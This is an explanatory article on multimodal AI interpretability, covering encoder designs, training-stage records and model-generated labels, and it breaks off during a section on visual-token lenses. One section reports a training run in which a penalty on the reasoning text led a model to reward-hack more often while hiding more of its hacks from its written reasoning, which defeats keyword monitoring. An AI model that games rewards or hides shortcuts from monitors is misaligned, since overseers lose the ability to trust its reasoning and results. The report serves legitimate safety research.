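# Interpreting AI models trained on images, speech and text

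## How models are built to handle images, speech and text

A multimodal model is an AI model that works with more than one kind of data, or modality. Most are language models that accept images as well as text. Omni-modal models also handle sound. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), a user gives the model a photo of a Swiss restaurant receipt and asks how much to pay for the sliced meat with an 18% tip. The dish costs 36.50 francs, and the model correctly answers 43.07 francs.

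Training, rather than a programmer, produced the steps that lead from that photograph to that number, in the form of billions of numerical weights. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what those weights do. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly as extracting the knowledge, mechanisms, features and relationships that a model has learned, to explain how and why it produces its outputs. Researchers developed most of the methods on text-only models. Lin and colleagues judged that many of them carry over with moderate adjustment, but listed the extraction of circuits (linked internal parts that together account for one answer) as an open problem for multimodal models. A year later, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced such circuits in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with about four billion parameters,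 in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. The lag could mean that multimodal models are harder to understand, or that the tools came late.

### From text to the next word

Before text enters a language model, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries. Each entry has its own learned vector, which in Gemma 3 4B is a list of 2,560 numbers. The question about the receipt therefore enters the model as a row of vectors, one per token, rather than as letters.

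The row then passes through a stack of layers (34 in Gemma 3 4B), and each layer adds something to every vector. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is called an activation, written $h_i^{(\ell)}$. Nearly all research on what models compute relies on activations.

A layer does its work in two steps. Attention moves information between positions. For each position the layer multiplies the activation by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then computes

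$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weight $a_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. In ordinary text $j$ and $m$ run only over positions up to and including $i$, so nothing flows backwards from later words. A layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side. The feed-forward network, or MLP, comes next and transforms each vector on its own, without reference to its neighbours.

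After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, where $y_t$ is the actual next token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. To write an answer, including one about a photograph, the model produces one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

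In five of every six layers of Gemma 3, attention reaches back only 1,024 tokens. This matters for tracing information through the model, because if an image is further back than that, a new word can draw on it directly only in the remaining layers.

### One photograph and one spoken sentence

To add a photograph to that row, the model must convert the pixels into vectors of the right length. In Gemma 3 4B, an encoder does most of this conversion. The encoder is a separate network of 417 million parameters, based on a published design called SigLIP. It accepts only square images of 896 × 896 pixels, so software resizes the photograph first. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder divides the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Since 896 / 14 = 64, the grid is 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. Each patch starts as 588 colour values (14 × 14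 × 3) and becomes a vector, which picks up information from the rest of the picture as it passes through the encoder's own attention layers.

A pooling step then averages every 4 × 4 block of these vectors into one. This shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, leaving 256 vectors, and a linear projection brings each to the language model's width of 2,560. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. Each nominally covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, although the encoder's attention has already mixed in information from elsewhere in the image. About 2.4 million colour values have become 655,360 numbers. The visual tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and the same 34 layers process them all. Yang and colleagues note that Gemma 3's visual tokens, unlike tokens under the usual rule, can attend to later visual tokens as well as earlier ones.

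An image can lose much of its detail before it reaches the language model's first layer. Google DeepMind tested image encoders with three input sizes on a small Gemma model, pooling the output to 256 tokens each time. On DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, the score rose from 31.9 at 256 pixels a side to 45.4 at 448 and 59.8 at 896. Cutting a large image into crops and encoding each one separately raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 72.8 to 81.0. So when a model misreads a price on a receipt, the digits may already have been too blurred in the visual tokens. If so, studying only the language model would not reveal the cause.

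Speech is processed in a similar way. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an omni-modal model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A four-second spoken sentence, recorded at 16,000 measurements a second, starts as a list of 64,000 numbers. Software converts the list into a mel-spectrogram, a table of the energy in 128 frequency bands, with a new row every 10 milliseconds, or about 400 rows in total. The audio encoder shrinks the table sixteenfold along the time axis and runs the result through attention layers. This produces 25 audio tokens, each covering about 160 milliseconds. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a word lasts about 400 milliseconds, so it spans two or three audio tokens, and the boundaries between tokens need not line up with the boundaries between words.

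The rate is a design choice. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes an open model whose audio encoder produces 12.5 tokens a second, so the same sentence would become 50 tokens.

### Three designs

**Paired encoders.** The image encoders in these models descend from systems that produce no text at all. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of $N$ matching pairs and, as *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, raises the similarity of the $N$ real pairs while lowering that of the $N^2 - N$ wrong pairings. The contrastive loss that does this is

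$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the vector of image $i$ and the vector of caption $j$. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near misses from the right match. The first term in the brackets is small when image $i$ is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch, and the second is small when caption $i$ is closer to its own image than to the others. SigLIP uses a variation that classifies each pairing separately as a match or not.

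The scale of training has grown a great deal. According to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, processed 40 billion image-text examples during training in batches of about 32,000, so each batch contained roughly a billion wrong pairings. The loss rewards the encoder for capturing whatever distinguishes one caption's image from another's. It gives little direct reward for capturing details that captions seldom mention, such as which way a cup handle points, and a language model that later relies on this encoder inherits that weakness.

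The same idea works without text. Hinkel (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed Jim Glass, a speech researcher at MIT whose group began by giving a model pictures with matching and mismatching spoken captions. The model learned to associate the sounds of "lighthouse" with pictures of lighthouses.

**Adapter-based models.** To get answers in words, developers join an encoder like CLIP's to a language model that already exists. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this in LLaVA, with a single matrix as the connection:

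$$\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W}\cdot\mathbf{Z}_v, \qquad \mathbf{Z}_v = g(\mathbf{X}_v)$$

$\mathbf{X}_v$ is the image, $g$ the CLIP encoder and $\mathbf{Z}_v$ the vectors it produces. $\mathbf{W}$ is the projector, and $\mathbf{H}_v$ contains the visual tokens, now as long as the language model's word vectors. Later models often use a small MLP in place of $\mathbf{W}$. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the input that results as one concatenated row

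$$\text{input} = (p_1, p_2, \dots, p_m, e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)$$

with $m$ visual tokens $p$ followed by $n$ text tokens $e$. The training loss is the one for text, except that only the caption or answer counts towards it. The visual tokens have no correct values of their own. They are good if the words that follow them come out right.

Liu and colleagues first trained $\mathbf{W}$ alone, with the weights of the encoder and the language model fixed, or frozen. They compared this stage to training a visual tokenizer for the language model. Then they trained $\mathbf{W}$ and the language model together on instructions and replies, keeping the encoder frozen. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a tutorial, credits most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to this second stage and little to the architecture.

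Even this simple connection works to some extent, which is surprising. Krojer and colleagues trained only a three-layer projector between various frozen encoders and frozen language models, then had an AI judge score the captions from 1 to 10. The captions averaged 6.8 with CLIP or SigLIP as the encoder and 4.4 with DINOv2, which was trained without any text. The DINOv2 captions were poor but much better than gibberish. Qwen2-VL, a finished model of similar size, scored 8.5.

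**Jointly trained models** learn from several modalities together from early in their training. In the purest version, images and text share one network from the start, with no encoder taken from another model. Chameleon (2024) converts images into discrete codes, so that a piece of a picture becomes an entry in a vocabulary, as a word does. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent models that follow this scheme, including Emu3.5 and LongCat-Next. It also reports that fusion through a vision encoder remains the dominant approach among models that take in images and answer in text.

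Many models fall between the two designs. Qwen Team trained Qwen3.5-Omni on a mix of single-modality and cross-modal data from early in pretraining, but the model has separate encoders for vision and audio. Google DeepMind included images in the pretraining of Gemma 3's language model while keeping the image encoder frozen.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one model in the family, Gemma 4 12B, that has no encoders. One large matrix multiplication replaces a vision encoder of 550 million parameters. It processes image patches of 48 × 48 pixels, and each patch also receives a marker for its position in the image. Sound goes in as raw 40-millisecond chunks of 640 measurements each, so the four-second sentence becomes 100 audio tokens.

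Dropping the encoder seems to make images less useful to a model, though how much less is uncertain. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* measures how much an image helps a model predict the accompanying text, in nats, a unit of information. Encoder-based models gained between 0.65 and 0.82 nats, and the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B between 0.53 and 0.76, depending on the release, the format and the number of visual tokens. With about 260 visual tokens each, the encoder-based Gemma 4 26B-A4B gained 0.20 nats more than the 12B, but the two models also differ in size and architecture, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the encoder. The gap was much larger in small models. A decoder with 323 million parameters gained 0.70 nats with a frozen encoder and at most 0.07 without one, though the encoder had the benefit of its own earlier training.

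### What developers disclose

The technical reports of 2025 and 2026 give enough detail to compare several designs side by side.

| Model | Path for images | Path for sound | When images enter training | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 417M-parameter encoder, 256 tokens | none | pretraining | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 31B | 550M-parameter encoder, at most 1,120 tokens | none | pretraining | Google DeepMind |
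| Gemma 4 12B | no encoder, 48 × 48 patches | no encoder, 40 ms per token | pretraining | Google DeepMind |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | encoder, 1,024 to 13,312 patches before a fourfold reduction | encoder, 80 ms per token | after the language model's text training | NVIDIA |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | encoder | encoder, 160 ms per token | early pretraining | Qwen Team |

Every method that reads or alters a model's activations needs the model's weights, but developers sometimes publish a design without them. Alibaba offers Qwen3.5-Omni through an online interface, whereas NVIDIA released Nemotron's weights and part of its training data.

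Much less is public about closed models. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes the architecture in one sentence, as a transformer with "native multimodal support for text, vision, video and audio inputs". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* uses nearly the same phrase and adds that the Gemini 2.5 models are mixtures of experts, which activate only part of their weights for each token. These descriptions don't specify whether images pass through a separate encoder, whether that encoder stayed frozen, or how many tokens a picture becomes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published for the EU's AI Act, covers the types and quantities of training data and includes OpenAI's declaration that the model is not a fine-tune of an earlier one.

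The word "native" reveals little about how a model is built. NVIDIA applies it to the audio support of Nemotron, which is a language model with encoders and projectors attached. Google DeepMind applies it to the whole Gemma 4 family, which includes models with frozen encoders. An and colleagues reserve it for models in which the modalities are part of the core architecture, but they also describe Nemotron as having a "unified architecture", which NVIDIA's own description hardly supports. To know what is inside a model, a reader has to look for the encoder, the projector and the order of training.

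### What changes for someone looking inside

The input to a text-only model is easy to read because each vector belongs to a known vocabulary entry that a researcher can look up. A visual token, however, can be any vector the projector produces. Krojer and colleagues note that earlier studies, which searched for the vocabulary entry nearest to each visual token at the input, rarely found a meaningful one. Audio tokens are also hard to interpret, since 160 milliseconds of speech may be half a syllable and some breath. Models with discrete image codes are a partial exception because each code has a vocabulary entry, but that entry is a number rather than readable text.

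A model can also receive the same concept in several forms. "Lighthouse" may come in as typed text, a photograph, a spoken word, or letters on a sign in a photograph. Researchers have to measure whether the model represents these inputs in the same way. Image vectors and text vectors often occupy separate regions of a shared space, a separation called the modality gap, and a part of the model that responds to the written word may not respond to the picture.

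The encoder is a second network with its own layers and activations. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) breaks down activations inside the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, another open model. Gemma 3's 4B, 12B and 27B versions share one frozen encoder, so an account of it applies to all three. By contrast, InternVL3's developers kept adapting their encoder during joint training, so findings about the original encoder may not apply to the adapted one. Gemma 3's encoder also differs slightly from the public SigLIP, because Google DeepMind fine-tuned it on visual assistant tasks before freezing it.

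Removing the encoder, as in Gemma 4 12B, leaves one network to explain instead of two, but the language model's own layers must then recognize objects from pixels. Models that speak add another network. Qwen3.5-Omni has a "Thinker" that produces text and a "Talker" that turns the Thinker's output into speech. In the earlier open model described in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker used the Thinker's audio and visual features but no longer used its internal representations of text, so a full explanation of the spoken answer would have to cover both networks.

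### Information that is present and information that is used

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a lighthouse with red and white stripes and, when asked about the colours, answers "red and white". A researcher collects the model's activations from many photographs and trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the colour from them. If the probe does well on photographs outside its training set, the activations contain information about the colour. The model may still not have used that information to answer. Many written descriptions mention red-and-white lighthouses, so a language model could give the same answer from the word "lighthouse" alone.

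To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change it. The researcher can replace the activations at the visual tokens with those from a photograph of a green lighthouse, then let the run continue. If the answer changes to "green", those activations affected the answer. If it stays "red and white", the colour information may have been present but unused, or it may have reached the answer by another path that the replacement did not affect.

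Lin and colleagues distinguish probes and similar tools, which passively map what a model's activations encode, from causal methods, which intervene and record the effect. Yang and colleagues draw the same distinction and classify attention analysis, like probing, as correlational. A large weight $a_{ij}$ between a word and an image patch shows that information could flow between them, but not that the answer depended on it.

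Both kinds of evidence can mislead. A powerful enough probe may produce an answer by combining information that the model never combines. An intervention may push activations into a state that no real input would produce, in which case the change in output is weak evidence of how the model normally works. The gap between the two kinds of evidence also matters in practice. Glass told Hinkel that models sometimes hold an internal representation of a phenomenon that then disappears, "maybe due to subsequent fine-tuning or something", and that his group looks for ways to make the ability re-emerge. A small amount of training might restore the ability if the representation is still there and later layers have only stopped using it, but the model would have to learn it again if fine-tuning erased the representation.

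## Documenting the training stages and where human labels were replaced

A training record lists everything that changed a model's weights, in order. For each stage, it gives the data and how much of it was used, the parts of the model that could change, and who or what supplied the right answers. The record can rule out some explanations of how the finished model works, though it can't provide one itself. For example, if an image encoder was frozen during a stage, none of its features can have come from that stage. The record also suggests where to look for faults, since a model trained on another model's captions may have learned the captioner's mistakes.

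Few developers publish enough to document a model's training stages and where human labels were replaced. NVIDIA comes close with Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, whose technical report covers twelve rounds of training in some detail.

### A worked record

The record has to begin before the first of those rounds because NVIDIA assembled the model from three existing networks: a language model (Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B), a vision encoder (C-RADIOv4-H) and the encoder of a speech recognizer (Parakeet). The projectors were new, but each of the three networks has its own training history, documented separately, so a complete record would need three more like this one.

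The model then went through seven stages of supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to reproduce given answers. In each stage, any part not listed in the "Trained" column stayed frozen.

| Stage | Main data | Samples | Tokens | Trained | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Captions, documents, questions about images | 9.35M | 15.5B | vision projector | partly the stage 1 data |
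| 1 | Images, video, text | 86.3M | 214.8B | everything except the audio parts | people, public datasets, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS, two document-reading models |
| 2 | Speech with transcripts | 59.2M | 11.4B | audio projector | Granary, a speech dataset |
| 3 | Speech, music, other sounds | 242.0M | 100.5B | audio encoder and projector | transcripts, Qwen3-Omni, music software, GPT-OSS-120B |
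| 4 | All modalities | 30.5M | 57.3B | everything | earlier sources, with Qwen3-Omni and GPT-OSS-120B for video with sound |
| 5 | Longer video, reasoning | 6.08M | 33.5B | everything | mainly Qwen3-Omni and GPT-OSS-120B for video with sound |
| 6 | Very long documents | 623K | 34.0B | everything except the audio parts | unnamed vision-language models |

The stages add up to 434.1 million samples and 466.9 billion tokens. Both figures count repeats, and the tokens include prompts that the training loss ignores, so the model learned to write much less text than the total suggests. Token counts also make small datasets easy to overlook. Stage 4's safety data, about 23,000 samples, makes up roughly 0.04% of its tokens but could still shape what the model refuses to do. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, point out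 that instruction tuning uses relatively few samples, so an attacker can corrupt it with relatively few bad ones.

The last column matters most for interpretation, as an example from stage 5 shows. Software cut videos into 20-second clips, and a multimodal model such as Qwen3-Omni described the images and sound in each clip. A second model such as GPT-OSS-120B then turned the description into a question, an answer and a written chain of reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B accepts only text, so it had only the description to work from. If Qwen3-Omni mistook a lighthouse's foghorn for a ship's horn, the question and answer would repeat the mistake, and Nemotron would learn to associate the sound of a foghorn with ships. NVIDIA filtered its synthetic data, but a text-based check can't catch an error that is consistent throughout the text.

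Five rounds of reinforcement learning came next. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers, and its weights change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The first round used preference optimization, which often relies on people choosing between answers, but NVIDIA instead labelled candidate answers to visual questions by whether they were correct. The next four rounds covered text, images, all modalities, and text again. The text rounds reused material from other Nemotron models and combined automatically checkable tasks with human feedback. The image round had about 74,000 prompts and the all-modality round about 120,000, and programs with fixed rules graded the answers in both.

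For images, the reward is a weighted sum of two scores:

$$R = w_1\, r_{\text{outcome}} + w_2\, r_{\text{format}}, \qquad 0 \le R \le 1$$

The outcome score depends on whether the answer matches the reference. For questions about where to click on a screen, it depends on how close the click lands. The format score is highest when the model writes one block of reasoning followed by one boxed answer. For speech recognition, the reward is $1 - \text{WER}$, where WER (word error rate) is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

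Before the image round, NVIDIA used the model's own results to select its training data. It ran the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) eight times on each prompt and kept only prompts with a success rate below 0.8, which means at most six correct answers out of eight. A different checkpoint would have produced a different dataset, so reconstructing the training data would require the one NVIDIA used as well as the original pool of prompts.

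Even this record is incomplete. NVIDIA specifies that the text rounds changed only the language model, with its input word vectors frozen to limit drift, but doesn't say which parts changed in the image and all-modality rounds. It also doesn't give the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. People wrote some of the labels and some of the reasoning in stage 1, but NVIDIA doesn't say how much. In the all-modality round, the four listed kinds of image data add up to about 38,400 prompts, but the stated total for images is 32,000. The categories may overlap, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

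The language model also changed during training. Its score on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 89.1 in the original to 82.1 in the multimodal version. Its score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, rose from 71.5 to 74.2. A circuit found in the original may therefore work differently in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, or be missing.

### Other orders of training

Developers put the stages in different orders, and the order affects where a researcher should look. Qwen Team first trained Qwen3.5-Omni's vision and audio encoders separately against a fixed language model, starting with the small adapters and then moving to the encoders themselves. The main pretraining stage followed, with about 4 trillion tokens, of which 1.99 trillion were audio, 0.95 trillion images and 0.92 trillion text. Sound therefore made up almost half of that stage. In *LongCat-Flash-Omni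 Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, the model trains on about 16 trillion tokens of text before it receives any speech. Its speech stage then minimizes a weighted sum of four losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \lambda_k\,\mathcal{L}_k$$

One loss covers plain text, one covers the text in mixed speech-text data, and two cover audio. The coefficients $\lambda_k$ set how strongly each loss affects the shared weights. Two models trained on identical data with different coefficients could have quite different internals, so the documentation needs to include the coefficients as well as the datasets.

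*HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that gets its audio encoder in the third and last stage of pretraining. In that stage, only a lightweight adapter is trained, and only on speech recognition. Transcripts contain very little about tone of voice, so if the finished model recognizes sarcasm, a researcher would look for the source of that ability in the encoder's earlier training, the separate audio codes the model also uses, or the later fine-tuning.

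*OmniVinci* (2025) keeps both encoders frozen during joint training, so earlier studies of the encoders remain valid and attribution is even simpler. Its inventory of about 24 million samples also shows how easily errors can enter a record. It lists "speech-text conversations" twice, once with 5.3 million samples and once with 4.3 million. Judging by the percentages elsewhere in the inventory, the larger group is probably non-speech audio.

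### How human labels gave way to other signals

For older image classifiers, people assigned each photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. A developer could learn which distinctions the training was meant to teach by reading the list and the annotators' instructions. Each later source of supervision made training cheaper or possible at a larger scale, but left developers knowing less about these distinctions.

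Web captions were the first large-scale replacement for human labels. People wrote the captions used to train CLIP, but they wrote them for readers of web pages. A picture of a lighthouse might have the caption "red-and-white lighthouse at dusk" or "our holiday, day three". The developer knows that the images and captions belong together, but can no longer tell which properties of the images the model learned from the captions without analysing the captions.

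**Self-supervised encoders** learn without captions. DINOv2, for instance, learns to produce matching vectors for different crops of the same picture and to fill in hidden patches. The developer chooses which changes to a picture, such as cropping, should make no difference, but that choice gives little indication of which categories the encoder will form. Researchers have no list of intended concepts to compare with its features, although some visual tokens made from DINOv2's output are readable.

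**Model-written captions and answers** bring back explicit labels, often more detailed than those on the web, but the developer can no longer be sure that a person looked at the picture. Given a blurred image of a lighthouse, a captioning model may add red and white stripes because lighthouses in its training data often had them. In stage 1 of Nemotron's training, NVIDIA used Qwen3-VL models to replace noisy labels. This may well have improved the average label, but errors now come from a few models and may follow the same pattern across millions of examples. Mistakes by unrelated human annotators are more likely to differ and partly cancel out.

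**Distillation** trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. When the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, the expected loss for an input $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim p_T}\left[-\log p_S(\hat{y}\mid x)\right] = H(p_T) + \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible answer. The first term on the right, the teacher's entropy, doesn't depend on the student. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and reaches zero only when they are identical. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a student that copies the teacher's errors and habits along with its knowledge. Filtering changes the target to those of the teacher's answers that pass the filter, which removes only the errors that the filter can detect.

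Nemotron's reasoning traces and vision encoder both come partly from distillation. The encoder belongs to a family of models that learn to imitate several existing vision models at once. To find out what a distilled model was trained to reproduce, a developer would need the training records of the models it imitates, and other companies often developed those models. Gipiškis and colleagues list missing documentation between organizations as a separate risk, because the recipient of a dataset may misjudge its limits.

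A student can also do better than its teacher. Nemotron scores 55.2 on WorldSense, a test of questions about videos with sound, while Qwen3-Omni, which labelled some of Nemotron's training data, scores 54. The difference is small, but the teacher's behaviour still doesn't fully predict the student's.

**Graders in reinforcement learning** give the least specific signal. In the Swiss receipt example, a rule that compares numbers gives full marks for the correct total of 43.07 francs whether the model read the price, misread it and made a second error that cancelled the first, or guessed. The developer knows which answers earned a reward, but not which method the reward strengthened. To partly guard against answers that ignore the picture, NVIDIA included unanswerable questions and questions paired with the wrong image, which the model should decline to answer.

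When the grader is a model, the developer may also be unsure what earned the reward. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that if a grader favours longer answers or a particular political stance, a model trained against it could learn to exploit such weaknesses. They also cite evidence that models may favour their own text. Researchers are still working out how to predict what a model will learn from a given reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and describes the existing discussion as mostly qualitative.

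### Whether a longer pipeline means less understanding

These losses are the basis of a general argument that the more stages a model goes through, and the less of the supervision comes from people, the less anyone understands the result. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so its effect depends on all the stages before it, and the finished weights don't show which stage set them. Nemotron's twelve rounds could be switched on or off in $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations, and nobody will retrain the model thousands of times to measure how the rounds interact.

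When one model writes labels from another model's descriptions, developers can't ask an annotator what a label meant, as they at least could when people wrote the labels. Checking millions of generated labels by hand would defeat the purpose of generating them.

Versions of this worry are common in the literature on AI risk. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 papers and found that the sources of risk they describe include "complexity-induced knowledge gaps" and opaque networks. The review deliberately did not judge whether the claims were plausible, so it shows only that researchers hold the view. Gipiškis and colleagues make the narrower point that it is not known how a model's learned values change from one stage of training to the next.

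One good reply is that synthetic data can give a developer more control over content. Gipiškis and colleagues list it among the measures that reduce risk, because the trainer can set the statistical properties of the data. A developer who generates the training images can show lighthouses in every colour, so that a model that ignores the image and answers "red and white" will often be wrong. A developer who uses photographs from the web might not know that lighthouses and those colours are correlated in the data.

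NVIDIA chose the subjects, question types and amounts of its synthetic data, and generated more where it found gaps, but the models that wrote the answers determined the details. A developer can ask for a million questions about charts without knowing what errors the answers contain.

The second reply is that human labels never specified a model's internal representations in the first place. In supervised training the loss has the form

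$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the model's output on example $i$ and $y_i$ for the label. The weights affect the loss only through the output. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training images have the same loss, even if one recognizes a lighthouse by its tower and the other by the sea around it. Careful human labels could leave that difference entirely open. Human judgement is also less reliable than the argument assumes when tasks are hard: people who grade a model's answers can reward errors that they fail to notice.

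The argument and the second reply are largely about different things. Model-made labels do reduce what a developer knows about the teaching signal, and the loss is easy to see in Nemotron's case because several of the labelling models come from other companies. But knowing the teaching signal was never enough to know what the network had learned from it, and text-only models with far simpler training histories also needed interpretability research.

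Some training stages make a model easier to analyse, so the number of stages is also a poor measure of the difficulty. Stages 2 and 3 of Nemotron's training changed only the audio encoder and its projector, so any difference in behaviour between the start and end of those stages must come from those two parts. A single stage that trained every part on all the data would be simpler to describe, but it wouldn't let a researcher narrow down the source of a change in this way. A saved copy of the weights after each stage would help most, because it would allow model diffing, the comparison of a model's internals before and after training. The three checkpoints that NVIDIA released are all the finished model, at three levels of numerical precision. Outsiders can therefore compare the finished language model with the one it started from, but not with the versions in between.

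Whether the training method makes internals measurably harder to interpret is a matter for experiments, and counting stages won't settle it.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A record should also include what went wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

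Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures from a small run that was "not part of any production model", so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Over the course of the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

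If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, the two trends together mean that for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Google also had a comparable run from after "thought visibility was removed", which presumably means that the grader could no longer read the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the silence, although the evidence is a single comparison between two runs.

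All of these figures measure visible text, so they don't show whether the model's activations still represented a shortcut when its reasoning left it out. A probe trained on the hacks the model discussed openly might also detect the ones it didn't mention, or the penalty might have changed the activations too. These two possibilities have very different consequences for monitoring.

The training record should state which part of the output each reward depends on. Nemotron's format score, for example, depends on how the model lays out its reasoning. Rewarding format is much milder than penalizing content, but it still puts training pressure on the text that people later read as an explanation.

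### What the record should contain

A usable record has an entry for each of the following:

- **Starting parts.** The exact version of the language model and every encoder, and where to find their own training records.
- **Stages.** Their order, and the loss in each, including the weights of its terms.
- **Trained and frozen parts.** One list per stage, with reinforcement learning included.
- **Data.** Samples and tokens by modality and type, the number of repeats, and how many tokens count towards the loss.
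- **Labels.** Whether a person, a web page, a program or a model supplied them. For a model, also its version, its prompt and whether it received the image or sound itself or only a description.
- **Filters.** What they removed, and which checkpoint measured the difficulty if success rates decided what stayed.
- **Rewards.** The rule or model that did the grading, the formula, and the part of the output that it depends on.
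- **Checkpoints.** Which copies of the weights still exist from between the stages.
- **Accidents.** Faulty data, misapplied penalties and restarts, with the stage in which they occurred.

Old checkpoints can become useful in ways nobody foresaw. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody noticed this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A developer with checkpoints from each training stage could run such a test later and find out when the ability appeared.

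Developers of closed models publish much less. The passage on training data in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a model card for an earlier generation, lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for pretraining, and "vetted instruction tuning data", paired instructions and responses, and data on human preferences and tool use for later training. It doesn't give amounts or order, or specify who or what vetted the data or wrote the responses. Google DeepMind says it also used "novel reinforcement learning techniques" and a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but it doesn't describe the rewards.

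Outside pressure has so far led developers to disclose more about where their data comes from than about what models learned from it. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on disclosure, awards Google a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how publishers can opt out. This helps publishers, but it doesn't show which pages trained which part of a model. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra goes further by giving quantities. A researcher tracing a feature to its origin would still need the entries on frozen parts, label sources and rewards, which developers presumably keep in internal logs.

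## Reading what a visual token represents

A training record shows what could have shaped a visual token, but finding out what the token contains requires examining its activation. The simplest way is to compare the activation with vectors whose meaning is known and list the closest matches. Researchers call this kind of method a lens.

### One calculation, three sets of reference vectors

Krojer and colleagues describe the existing lenses with a single formula. Let $h_i^{(\ell)}$ be the activation of visual token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and let $r_1, \dots, r_N$ be reference vectors, each with a description. The lens gives every reference a score,

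$$s_j = f\big(h_i^{(\ell)},\, r_j\big)$$

and returns the descriptions with the highest scores, often the top five. Lenses differ in their reference vectors and in the function $f$, which is either the dot product $h \cdot r$ or the cosine similarity $h \cdot r / (\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert)$.

The embedding lens compares a visual token with the language model's input embeddings, which are learned vectors, one for each vocabulary entry. It returns the entries whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the token.

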